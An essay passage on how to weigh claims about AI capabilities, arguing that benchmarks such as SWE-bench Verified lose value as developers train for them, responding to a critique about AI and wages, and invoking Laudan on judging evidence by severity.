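Signals can lose their value over time. Once developers know that people trust a benchmark, they have a reason to train for it, and its questions spread into the training data. SWE-bench Verified was a much stronger test of capability in 2024 than in 2026. Publishing code was probably more informative when fewer researchers did it. A fixed list of approved signals would slowly become less reliable, as more of them became as easy to produce for false claims as for true ones.

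Some critics think that separating credible from inflated claims about AI focuses on the wrong question. Blix and Glimmer argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that employers can use AI to push down wages even if it does the work worse than people do. They may be right about wages, but a worker bargaining with such an employer would still want to know what the software can do.

Severity is a good criterion for judging whether anyone has yet shown that a claim is true, but a bad one for deciding who counts as a scientist. Laudan would probably have been content with that, because he wanted philosophers to ask how good the evidence for a claim is instead of whether the claim is scientific.
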